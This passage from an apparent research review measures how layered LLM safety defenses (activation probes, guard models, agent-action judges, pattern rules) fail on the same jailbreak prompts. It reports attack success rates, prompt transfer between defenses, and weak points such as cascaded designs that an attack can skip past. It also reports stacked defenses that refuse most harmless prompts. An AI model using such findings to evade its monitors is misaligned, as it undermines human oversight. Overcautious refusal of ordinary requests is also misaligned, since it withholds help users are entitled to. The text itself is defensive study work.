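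Another control is to run the undefended model on the same prompts as the defenses. Two layers that never intervene both pass on the model's own answers, so they succeed and fail on the same prompts and have a φ of 1. Two of the seven defenses in the study behaved this way on all 800 shared prompts. Their perfect correlation shows that their thresholds were too lax for these attacks, but it doesn't show that they detect the same features. The undefended run also helps identify layers that block many prompts but stop few successful attacks, because most of the prompts they block would have failed anyway.

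### Conditioning on difficulty

If difficulty explains a correlation, the correlation should shrink when researchers compare requests of equal difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated this in two ways. One uses the share of attacks that succeed on each request without any defense as the measure of difficulty, and calculates the correlation that remains after accounting for it. The other fits a statistical model to all the results:

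log-odds of a miss by defense d on request i = α_d + uᵢ.

α_d describes how weak the defense is, and uᵢ describes how easily an attack succeeds on the request, regardless of the defense. The model contains no other link between defenses, so its predicted φ is the correlation that difficulty alone would produce. Across six of the seven defenses, difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation by the first method and 83% by the second.

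The answer depends heavily on how researchers measure difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang measured it by how many of the other layers missed the same action. When those other layers were all language-model judges, difficulty explained 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on what counted as a miss. When Yang added a set of pattern-matching rules, the figures fell to 32% and 48%, because the rules' misses revealed little about what the judges found hard and so weakened the measure.

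If researchers measure difficulty poorly, some of its effect will remain after they adjust for it, and they could mistake that for a shared blind spot. If they base the measure on close relatives of the two defenses, they will count the defenses' common weakness as difficulty and remove it. The undefended model isn't an ideal measure for circuit breakers, since the circuit-breaker model is derived from it. It also measures how hard it is to obtain a harmful answer, which differs from how hard the prompt is to recognise.

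Neither study therefore treats the remaining correlation as proof of a common mechanism. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the network that all their defenses surround to explain the joint failures, but they point out that testing this would require changing the network while keeping the defenses the same. The equivalent test for circuit breakers would compare a related classifier with a matched but unrelated one. If the related classifier shared more of the circuit breakers' misses, the difference could not be explained by inputs that are hard for all detectors.

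Researchers can also test a suspected mechanism directly. Yang marked the dangerous actions that hid a command in encoded or indirect form, to see whether concealment made pairs of judges fail together. The pairs failed together less often on these actions than on the rest, but each pair had at most three joint misses there, so the test could rule out only a strong effect.

### Errors in the grading

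Researchers usually have a language model grade the answer to decide whether an attack succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader 6,474 pairs of identical requests, and its two verdicts differed in 4.7% of pairs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. They therefore graded each distinct answer five times, took the majority verdict, and gave identical answers the same label.

Random grading errors usually lower φ because they add disagreements unrelated to the defenses. Two sets of grades for the same answers had an average correlation of 0.93, which limits how much agreement between defenses the experiment can detect. Attack runs had a correlation of only 0.62, so most of the variation between them came from the attack rather than the grading.

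Consistent grading errors can raise φ, because a grader that always mistakes one kind of harmful answer for a harmless one may hide both defenses' misses on the same requests. The grader in this study refused to assess 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader from another developer assessed those 240 and found 167 successful attacks. Under the main attack, counting all of the first grader's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every defense except the guard model.

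In systems that can pass a case to a human, researchers also have to decide whether an escalation counts as a miss, which depends on whether anyone reviews the escalated cases. One of Yang's judges missed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions if a request for human review counted as a catch, and 55 if it counted as a miss. Its correlations with the other judges were between 0.15 and 0.25 under the first rule and at least 0.33 under the second.

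### Where φ is uninformative

The same judge shows that φ can be low despite a strong association when one layer misses very little. With escalations counted as catches, it missed 8 dangerous actions and another judge missed 95. Both judges missed 5 of the same actions, compared with about 1.4 expected if their misses were independent. The second judge missed 17% of all dangerous actions, but 5 of the 8 that the first missed. The odds of a miss by one judge were 8.5 times higher when the other had also missed, yet φ was only 0.15. With such unequal miss rates, it could not have exceeded about 0.27.

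With so few misses, one or two inputs can also change φ considerably. If a layer misses nothing, φ is undefined because that layer's results don't vary. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model that blocked 786 of their 800 shared prompts, and they conclude that correlations are most informative for weak defenses. They leave open how to measure strong ones.

The joint miss rate is also hard to estimate for strong defenses. Two layers that each miss 1% of inputs would both miss 0.01% of inputs if their misses were independent and 1% if their misses were perfectly correlated. Finding no joint misses in 300 inputs rules out only joint rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, so a developer could barely exclude perfect correlation from that result alone and could not confirm independence.

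Failing to detect a correlation does not establish independence. Yang found no significant correlation between the pattern-matching rules and any of the four judges. Yang then applied a stricter test, which asked whether the data could show that a miss by either the rules or the judge changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four rules-judge pairs passed after correction for multiple tests. All four passed a looser test, that φ lies between −0.30 and 0.30, but so did the pair of judges with the 8.5-fold association, so Yang didn't count passing it as evidence of independence.

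Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive according to a fixed distribution, and the actions in Yang's data did not adapt to the judges, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. In the 90/10 example, an attacker who learns to send only hard inputs raises the joint miss rate from 6.76% to 67%, while φ falls from 0.64 to 0 because all the remaining inputs are equally difficult. A low correlation is therefore reassuring only for inputs like those in the test, and an adaptive attacker will look for different ones.

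### What the risk argument establishes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use two extreme cases to show why correlated failures matter. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently, but a 10% risk if they always fail together.

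The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, so individual failure rates don't determine the risk of the whole system. A less reliable technique can therefore add more to a system than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize such techniques, and that developers proceed more cautiously if the available techniques share most of their failures.

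Variation in input difficulty can remove most of the benefit of combining layers, even if their failures aren't perfectly correlated. If ten layers had the miss rates in the 90/10 example, each would miss 82% of the hard inputs, independently of the others. The chance that all ten miss a hard input is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. Hard inputs are a tenth of the total, so the joint miss rate is about 1.4%, slightly worse than the single technique that fails 1% of the time.

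The argument isn't enough to determine where a real set of defenses falls between the extremes. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. They describe the analysis as exploratory and theoretical. They mention circuit breakers only as one example of a broader family and leave out monitoring, so they don't assess circuit breakers together with a safety classifier.

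Their failures also have broad causes, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. Nobody can repeat such conditions thousands of times to estimate a correlation. But researchers can give both defenses the same large set of adversarial prompts and count how many both miss.

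## Joint failures measured with internal and external detectors

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) attacked a chat model protected by seven safeguards and recorded which safeguards failed on the same harmful requests. In the study's first version, published in August, errors were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of safeguards they could measure (φ between 0.30 and 0.75). They concluded that the safeguards fail together because they all protect the same chat model.

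The revised version by Alotaibi and Ahmed uses separate random seeds and a no-defense baseline, and its results no longer support the original conclusion. It also tests two probes and a guard model on identical prompts, which makes it more useful here than studies that attack each kind of defense separately. The results below come from the revision.

### The stack and its guard model

Two of the seven layers are linear probes on the protected model, at layers 8 and 16. A guard model checks prompts and answers. A likelihood filter blocks prompts that contain improbable stretches of text, and a token-anomaly statistic detects unusual tokens. The other two layers don't block anything themselves. A refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions to encourage refusal, and a perturbation aggregator alters several copies of the user's prompt, generates an answer to each and returns one from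 the majority, whether most of them refuse or comply. The seven layers don't include circuit-breaker training.

Alotaibi and Ahmed identify the guard only as an 8-billion-parameter model and cite the original Llama Guard paper. Inan and colleagues built the original Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B, so Alotaibi and Ahmed presumably used a different model. Llama Guard 3 8B would fit the description. If they used it, the guard belongs to the same family as the protected models but doesn't share a checkpoint with them. Without knowing the guard's base model, nobody can use these results to judge how a guard's lineage affects joint failures.

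The main protected model is Vicuna-7B-v1.5, and the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat. Llama-2-7b-chat refuses far more readily, but both models were trained from Meta's pretrained Llama 2 7B, so comparing them shows the effect of their different later training.

The guard, the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic in this stack check prompts without using the protected model. Each blocked the same share of prompts on both models, and only the probes' block rates changed. Citing the first version, Yang describes every layer of the stack as a function of one target model, which is too broad.

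### What each layer stopped

The 100 harmful requests come from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs them with 100 similar harmless prompts. The table shows results for Vicuna. The researchers optimised the attack separately against each layer, and the last column combines three runs, for a total of 300 attempts.

| Layer | Plain harmful requests blocked | Attack prompts blocked | Attack success rate |
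|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | – | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 0% | 73% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | – | – | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | – | – | 65% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 3% |

Only the guard greatly reduced the attack success rate. The aggregator helped somewhat, and the other five layers left the rate within the margin of error for an undefended model. These results are specific to the attack. The likelihood filter blocked nothing here, but it blocked every prompt with a standard adversarial suffix.

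The middle-layer probe's failure is the most relevant because the probe detects harm well under ordinary conditions, separating plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.933. Under attack, its scores fell by an average of 66.4 points, and the highest score among 300 attack prompts was −10.5, below the blocking threshold of −5.2. Lowering the threshold would have blocked more harmless prompts. The existing threshold, set to block about 1% of an outside collection of harmless instructions, already blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

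The early-layer probe was a poor detector from the start. Its AUC was 0.643 for separating harmful from harmless requests but 0.866 for separating two collections of harmless text, so it mostly recognised topics or sources. The middle-layer probe partly shared this problem, with an AUC of 0.792 for separating the harmless collections.

On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but the chat model would have refused most of these anyway. Without any defense, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48, so the block count overstates the protection the probe added.

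### The same prompts on a probe and a guard

The researchers tested whether one prompt could pass several layers. They collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each layer and one against the undefended model, and tried all 800 prompts on every layer. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for four of the eight sets.

| Prompts optimised against | No defense | Middle-layer probe | Guard model |
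|---|---|---|---|
| The undefended model | 76% | 75% | 1% |
| The middle-layer probe | 73% | 73% | 2% |
| The guard model | 78% | 77% | 3% |
| The perturbation aggregator | 74% | 59% | 1% |

Prompts made for the undefended model passed the middle-layer probe almost as reliably as prompts made to evade it. The probe blocked only 30 of all 800 prompts. The attack apparently changed the activations the probe reads even when the search didn't account for the probe. The probe may also have learned from plain prompts a boundary that doesn't hold for prompts written in the attack's style, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

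Evading the middle-layer probe gave the attacker no clear advantage against the guard. Two of the 100 prompts made to pass the probe succeeded against the guard, compared with 1.4% of all 800 prompts. One more or one fewer success would change the comparison, and the researchers ran this test only once.

The internal detector failed almost completely against this attack, while the external one rarely failed. This is evidence against a shared blind spot for this pair of detectors on these prompts. It is weaker evidence about related detectors in general, because the guard may not be closely related to Vicuna.

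The full transfer table can mislead because four of the seven layers left nearly every answer unchanged, so prompts made for one of them were essentially prompts for the undefended model. Most of the success rates outside the guard's column are high, but they don't establish that attacks on one defense transfer readily to the others. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe did block 514 of 800 shared prompts, yet its record of successes and failures still had a correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model's.

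### Correlations under the first attack

When the researchers attacked each layer separately, the fifteen pairs without the guard had error correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the no-defense baseline of 0.620, but by at most 0.026, which is much less than the baseline varied between runs. So no pair shows more joint failure than the attack produces with no defense.

The two probes were the most likely pair to share a mechanism, because they read the same network and were trained on the same examples. They had the highest correlation, 0.646, but neither blocked any prompts in the attacks against it, so their agreement mostly reflects which requests the attack could get Vicuna to answer.

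Grading errors don't seem to explain the result. One of the researchers labeled 618 answers without seeing the automated grader's verdicts, focusing on cases where the grader had been inconsistent or had refused to judge. The researcher counted more attacks as successful than the grader had. When the human labels replaced the automated ones, the baseline fell slightly to 0.594, and no pair without the guard exceeded it.

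Pairs that included the guard had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110, but this doesn't establish that the guard fails independently. The guard let 3% of attacks succeed and the middle-layer probe let 73% succeed, and two layers with those rates can't have a φ above about 0.11. This pair's φ averaged 0.063 across the three runs. In two of them it was about 0.10, close to the maximum, which means that nearly all the requests that got past the guard also got past the probe. That would often happen by chance, because the probe fails on almost three quarters of requests.

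Difficulty accounted for much less of the correlation on Llama-2 than on Vicuna:

| Protected model | Average φ | After accounting for difficulty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.585 | 0.171 | 71% |
| Llama-2 | 0.285 | 0.187 | 34% |

The remaining correlation is almost the same in both rows, so the percentages are weak evidence that the layers on Llama-2 share anything beyond difficult requests. The percentages differ because Llama-2 had less correlation to explain. This is partly because the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, compared with 74 for Vicuna. With so few successes, the Llama-2 baseline also varied too much between runs to distinguish any pair from it.

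### A second attack changes the guard's result

The researchers repeated the Vicuna experiment with a second family of attacks, in which another language model revises the prompt. This attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the first. As expected, it did worse than the first attack against the undefended model and every layer except the guard, but it did much better against the guard.

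| Layer | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74% | 22% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Each attack was tried on the guard 300 times. In 55 cases only the second attack succeeded, and in six only the first did. The second did better even though it had about a thirtieth of the first one's search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the first attack tended to produce prompts that the guard flagged as attacks, whereas the second produced wording that the guard classified as harmless.

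The attack's success rate was 19% with the guard and 22% on the undefended model, so the guard may have added little protection against this attack. But the two figures come from separate searches, so they don't show how often the guard would have blocked prompts that worked on the undefended model.

The results also don't show a shared blind spot between the guard and the middle-layer probe. The second attack got past the probe in 62 attempts and past the guard in 58, but it used different prompts for each, and the two sets of successes could share anywhere from 0 to 58 requests. To measure a shared blind spot, the researchers would have needed to test each of the second attack's prompts on both the guard and the probe, which they didn't do.

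The correlations among the other layers support the earlier finding. The baseline for the second attack was 0.296, and only one of the fifteen pairs without the guard exceeded it, by 0.030. Difficulty explained 48% of the average correlation.

### What happened when the layers worked together

The researchers next attacked several assembled stacks. For comparison, they predicted each stack's attack success rate from the separate experiments, counting a request as vulnerable only if the attack had succeeded against every layer in the stack.

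| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers without the guard, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| The two probes, Vicuna | 67% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Six layers without the guard, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The seven-layer stack was not measurably safer than the guard alone, but attacks already succeeded so rarely against the guard that the experiment couldn't have detected much improvement. Without the guard, combining the other six layers on Vicuna lowered the attack success rate by 7.4 percentage points compared with the best single layer, less than the predicted 17.4. On Llama-2, the six layers together did no better than the best of them, the refusal-priming prompt.

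Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers. Some of it would appear without any interaction, because the attack is random. Suppose two defenses do nothing at all. The attack succeeds on 74% of Vicuna's requests in each of two separate runs, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.62. The share of requests on which both runs succeed is

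0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67.

The predicted attack success rate for this useless stack would be 67%, but the actual rate would be about 74%. These figures nearly match those for the two probes. In all four pairs, the measured rate exceeded the prediction by 7 to 9 percentage points, which is about the gap in this calculation. Combining six experiments gives random failures more chances to lower the prediction. A better test of interaction would compare each stack with repeated runs against a single layer, or with the same number of undefended runs.

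The results for harmless prompts are harder to explain by randomness, because they didn't involve an attack search. Vicuna alone refused 8 of the benchmark's 100 harmless prompts, and adding the guard raised that to 26. When the seven layers were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single layer. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

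Layers that change the model's answers probably caused much of this. The priming prompt makes refusal more likely, and the aggregator then generates several answers under those altered instructions, so together they can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. Leaving out the guard only reduced refusals from 83 to 82. Circuit breakers also change what the protected model generates, so developers can't assume that false refusals from circuit breakers add to those from a classifier. The size of the effect would depend on the circuit breakers, which this experiment didn't test.

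For Vicuna under the first attack, adding six layers to the guard improved security by less than one percentage point and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. The small gain doesn't justify the added refusals, even before considering the extra computation. Under the second attack, the guard left a larger number of successful attacks for other layers to stop, but the researchers didn't test that attack on the assembled stack.

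### Anthropic's probe and external classifiers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found a more useful combination of detectors. They trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model, and compared it with two external classifiers. They built the larger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller one from an internal model about a third its size. All three detectors assessed the answer together with the prompt.

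The researchers tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None came from people whose exchanges the researchers had used to train the classifiers. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. At that setting, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It outperformed the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one.

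To compare what the detectors had learned, the researchers ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and calculated the Spearman rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here d is the difference between an exchange's two ranks and n is the number of exchanges. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores did. Cunningham and colleagues plot the coefficients but state only their order in the text. They take this as evidence that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do.

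Rank correlation differs from error correlation, however. In the invented example below, all five exchanges are harmful, and a detector misses any exchange it scores below 0.5.

| Exchange | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Detectors B and C each have a rank correlation of 0.5 with detector A, but A and B miss the same two exchanges, while A and C share only one miss. This can happen because rank correlation uses the order of all the exchanges, including those that every detector blocks easily, while a joint miss rate depends only on which exchanges score below both detectors' thresholds.

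As a more practical test, the researchers combined each pair of detectors by taking a weighted average of their logits, or log-odds of harm. The probe and Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers brought only a modest improvement. The researchers chose the weights for each pair that worked best on the test data, which can make the results look better than they are. However, equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain that pair's improvement.

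Averaging the two detectors' logits can catch an attack that one of them misses. If the probe gives a logit of −1 and the classifier gives 3, the average is 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of harm. But if the probe gives −4, the average is −0.5 and the probability falls to 38%, even though the classifier's logit alone corresponds to 95%. A system that blocks when either detector's probability exceeds 50% would stop both exchanges, but it would also raise more false alarms.

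The improvement suggests that a probe and a classifier from the same company's family of models can still complement each other. It doesn't show that they come from closely related checkpoints. Nor does it show that reading internal activations was responsible, because the detectors also differed in size, architecture and training labels. The probe learned from probabilities assigned by a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, and used about a quarter of the training exchanges. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so some of its distinctive signal may have been sensitivity to scientific topics.

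Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Alotaibi and Ahmed varied the base model while holding the rest of the system fixed, so neither study isolates the effect of lineage.

### Red-teaming the combined system

The red-teamers wrote the 7,000 exchanges before the researchers tested the new combination, so they had not adapted their attacks to it. To address this limitation, Cunningham and colleagues had people red-team the production design, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could submit prompts to the defended model and change their approach when an attempt failed.

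The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Compute is relative to the first system.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
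| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by Haiku classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production system needed about an eighth as much computation as the two external classifiers, though it refused somewhat more of the ordinary traffic.

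The improvement in robustness is less certain because it depends on a single vulnerability. At the rate for the two external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, with about a 48% chance of one or none. The red-teaming campaigns also covered different protected models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some campaigns. The result is consistent with a benefit from the probe but is too uncertain for a precise estimate of its size.

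Still, in about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. This is stronger evidence than the fixed set of exchanges that human attackers find the combination hard to defeat, but it doesn't rule out a more capable attacker. Experts outside the reward program, using automated tools and considerable effort, found attacks on the earlier system of two external classifiers that worked across the target questions.

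The rank correlations don't capture another weakness of the design. The Haiku classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attack that lowers the probe's score enough never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have caught it. This is harder to do because the probe has a low threshold and keeps checking while the model writes its answer. Running both detectors on every exchange would remove the dependence on the probe, but also most of the savings.

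These experiments apply only indirectly to circuit breakers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the probes screened the prompt before the model answered, whereas circuit breakers can also activate as a harmful answer begins to form, so a prompt that evades the probes won't necessarily evade circuit breakers. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues evaded monitors that read the internal representations of circuit-breaker models. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a staged attack to defeat a layered pipeline of external classifiers.

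## Choosing detectors that fail differently

A new detector adds protection only if it catches inputs that the other defenses miss. Developers can choose one that differs from those defenses in its base model, the company that made it, its training data, the text it checks or the kind of mechanism it uses. These differences usually occur together, because a classifier from another company tends to have its own base model and training data. Few studies separate their effects, so the evidence is much better for some differences than for others.

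### Base model and developer

The largest comparisons of errors across language models come from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not from safety classifiers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

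On HELM, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the Hugging Face questions, which have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The researchers then fitted a regression to find which pairs agreed most. The table gives its predicted agreement for several kinds of pair, with the other variables held constant.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
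|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 46.4% | 62.4% |
| Same company and base architecture, average accuracy | 54.0% | – |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 44.8% | 73.7% |

Models with a common origin clearly make more similar errors in the Hugging Face data. On HELM, though, accuracy affects error similarity much more than company does, so two strong models from different companies tend to make more similar errors than two average models from the same company. On the résumé task, Kim and colleagues found no statistically clear effect of sharing a company, but more accurate models again made more similar errors.

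Models from different companies can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

This measure doesn't carry over directly to safety classifiers. A classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" misses a harmful input by answering "safe", so any two classifiers that miss it give the same answer. The relevant measure for them is how often both miss the same input.

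Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that can handle both cases:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own stated probabilities, and c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts, and 1 is the maximum. With only two possible answers and no probabilities, c_obs is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong. For the two judges in Yang's study that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, this share was 89.3%, compared with 81.1% under independence. Their κ is therefore about 0.43, which equals their φ because their miss rates were the same.

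Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. A preliminary analysis also suggested that changing the network architecture may not be enough to make models err differently.

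Both studies are correlational, and neither tested attacks or harmful requests. They still give developers reason to expect less from changing the base model, because the models that make the best classifiers on their own are probably also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

Yang tested the effect of changing developers more directly, using judges that decide whether to block an AI agent's actions. The original panel had three Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5, and Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When requests for human review counted as misses, φ between the DeepSeek judge and each of the others was 0.40 to 0.50, within the range of 0.33 to 0.60 for pairs in the original panel. Changing the developer therefore did not visibly reduce joint misses, though the DeepSeek judge saw only 431 of the 560 dangerous actions.

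### Training data

Neither Kim and colleagues' regression nor Goel and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that training data deserves separate attention because models from different companies usually learn from overlapping public text. Switching vendors changes the company-specific training methods and some of the model's ancestry, but most of the pretraining data may stay the same.

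In support, the paper cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. Shared training data would explain this, but so would the difficulty of writing secure C. Telling these explanations apart would require training the same base model on different data.

The source of a classifier's labels may matter too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially been less alike (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy). Labels from a model unlike the classifier's base model might similarly help the classifier recognise harm that the base model overlooks. But the experiment measured accuracy,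 so it doesn't show that the classifier would miss different inputs from those another detector misses.

Fine-tuning data is the easiest part of a detector for a developer to control. A developer could fine-tune two classifiers from the same base model on different collections of harmful prompts, then test both on harmful prompts from neither collection. Counting the prompts that both miss would show how much changing the data alone reduces shared blind spots.

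### The text a detector reads

An output classifier can catch an attack that an input classifier built from the same model misses, because the two classifiers receive different information.

In Yang's data, the DeepSeek judge assessed 819 actions twice, once with a human-written description of each action and once without, with nothing else changed. It gave the same verdict 88% of the time. In one collection, its miss rate was 10.2% with the description and 10.5% without. In another, it missed none of the 87 dangerous actions with the description and 5 without.

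That improvement overstates what a developer could achieve, because the descriptions often named the threat the detector was supposed to find. But it shows that different text can change which inputs a detector misses even when the model is the same, though the benefit depends on how much the extra text reveals.

Reading activations instead of text is a larger change. Anthropic found that a probe paired with an external classifier did better than two external classifiers paired together, but those detectors also differed in size and training labels.

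### Learned models and fixed rules

Joint misses fall most clearly when detectors use different mechanisms. Yang tested a stack of detectors on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud account's permissions. The stack included the four original judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns without using a language model. The table compares two pairs of detectors on the 560 actions that the stack should have blocked.

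| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.32 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | 2.06 |

The last column converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, n independent layers with that miss rate would all miss an input with probability gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

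n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the two judges, g is 0.1054 and the joint miss rate is 0.0518, so n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) ≈ 1.32. The second judge added about a third as much as an independent layer would have.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. When requests for human review counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were worth 1.65, less than the rules paired with any single judge.

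The count is hard to interpret if the miss rates are very unequal. Yang also tried a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. The list and a judge together counted as 1.91 to 1.97 layers, close to the count for independent detectors. The count would have been at least 1.83 even if the list had missed everything the judge missed, so we can infer little from the high count about whether their misses were related.

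No attacker adapted to any of these layers. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so an equivalent count near 2 is no assurance that the two layers would stop an attacker who deliberately tries to evade both.

The rules also did much worse on unfamiliar cases. Their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and patched them using another, and the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those. They missed 52.9% in the third collection, which covered areas such as cloud identity and software supply chains. Pairs that included the rules still had better point estimates there, but with only 87 dangerous actions the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

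A fourth collection, from another research team, gave a weaker result. The rules missed 77% of its 558 dangerous code snippets, and the three language-model judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 means that two layers' misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means that they are independent, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairing the rules with a judge still gave less overlap than pairing two judges, but the misses were far from independent.

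### Earlier attempts to build in diversity

For decades, engineers have built systems separately in the hope that they would fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes how Knight and Leveson, in 1986, tested programs that 27 programmers at two universities had written from the same specification. The programmers did not communicate, yet their programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

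The 2026 repetition used programs written by five AI coding tools in three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed an initial test, 27 made no errors in a million further trials. Among the other 21, 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool (65%), so changing the tool helped only a little.

Most of the common failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the tools.

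Combining programs helped anyway. A single program failed 387 times per million trials on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. A majority vote can't remove an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. A safety stack that blocks whenever any layer flags a problem is less vulnerable to shared errors, because it needs only one layer that doesn't make them.

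None of those programs faced an attacker, but image classifiers have, and researchers have trained groups of them to have different weaknesses. *DVERGE* (2020) reports that only 3% to 6% of the adversarial images that fooled one of its three networks also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for an earlier method of encouraging diversity. Training can therefore reduce attack transfer, though low transfer doesn't show that the group would resist images made to fool all three networks at once.

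In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of defenses against an attacker who knew every component in full. Two had components that their designers had chosen to complement each other, and the third joined three detectors from unrelated projects. None of the combinations, including the third, was much harder to defeat than its strongest component, measured by how much the attacker had to change an image.

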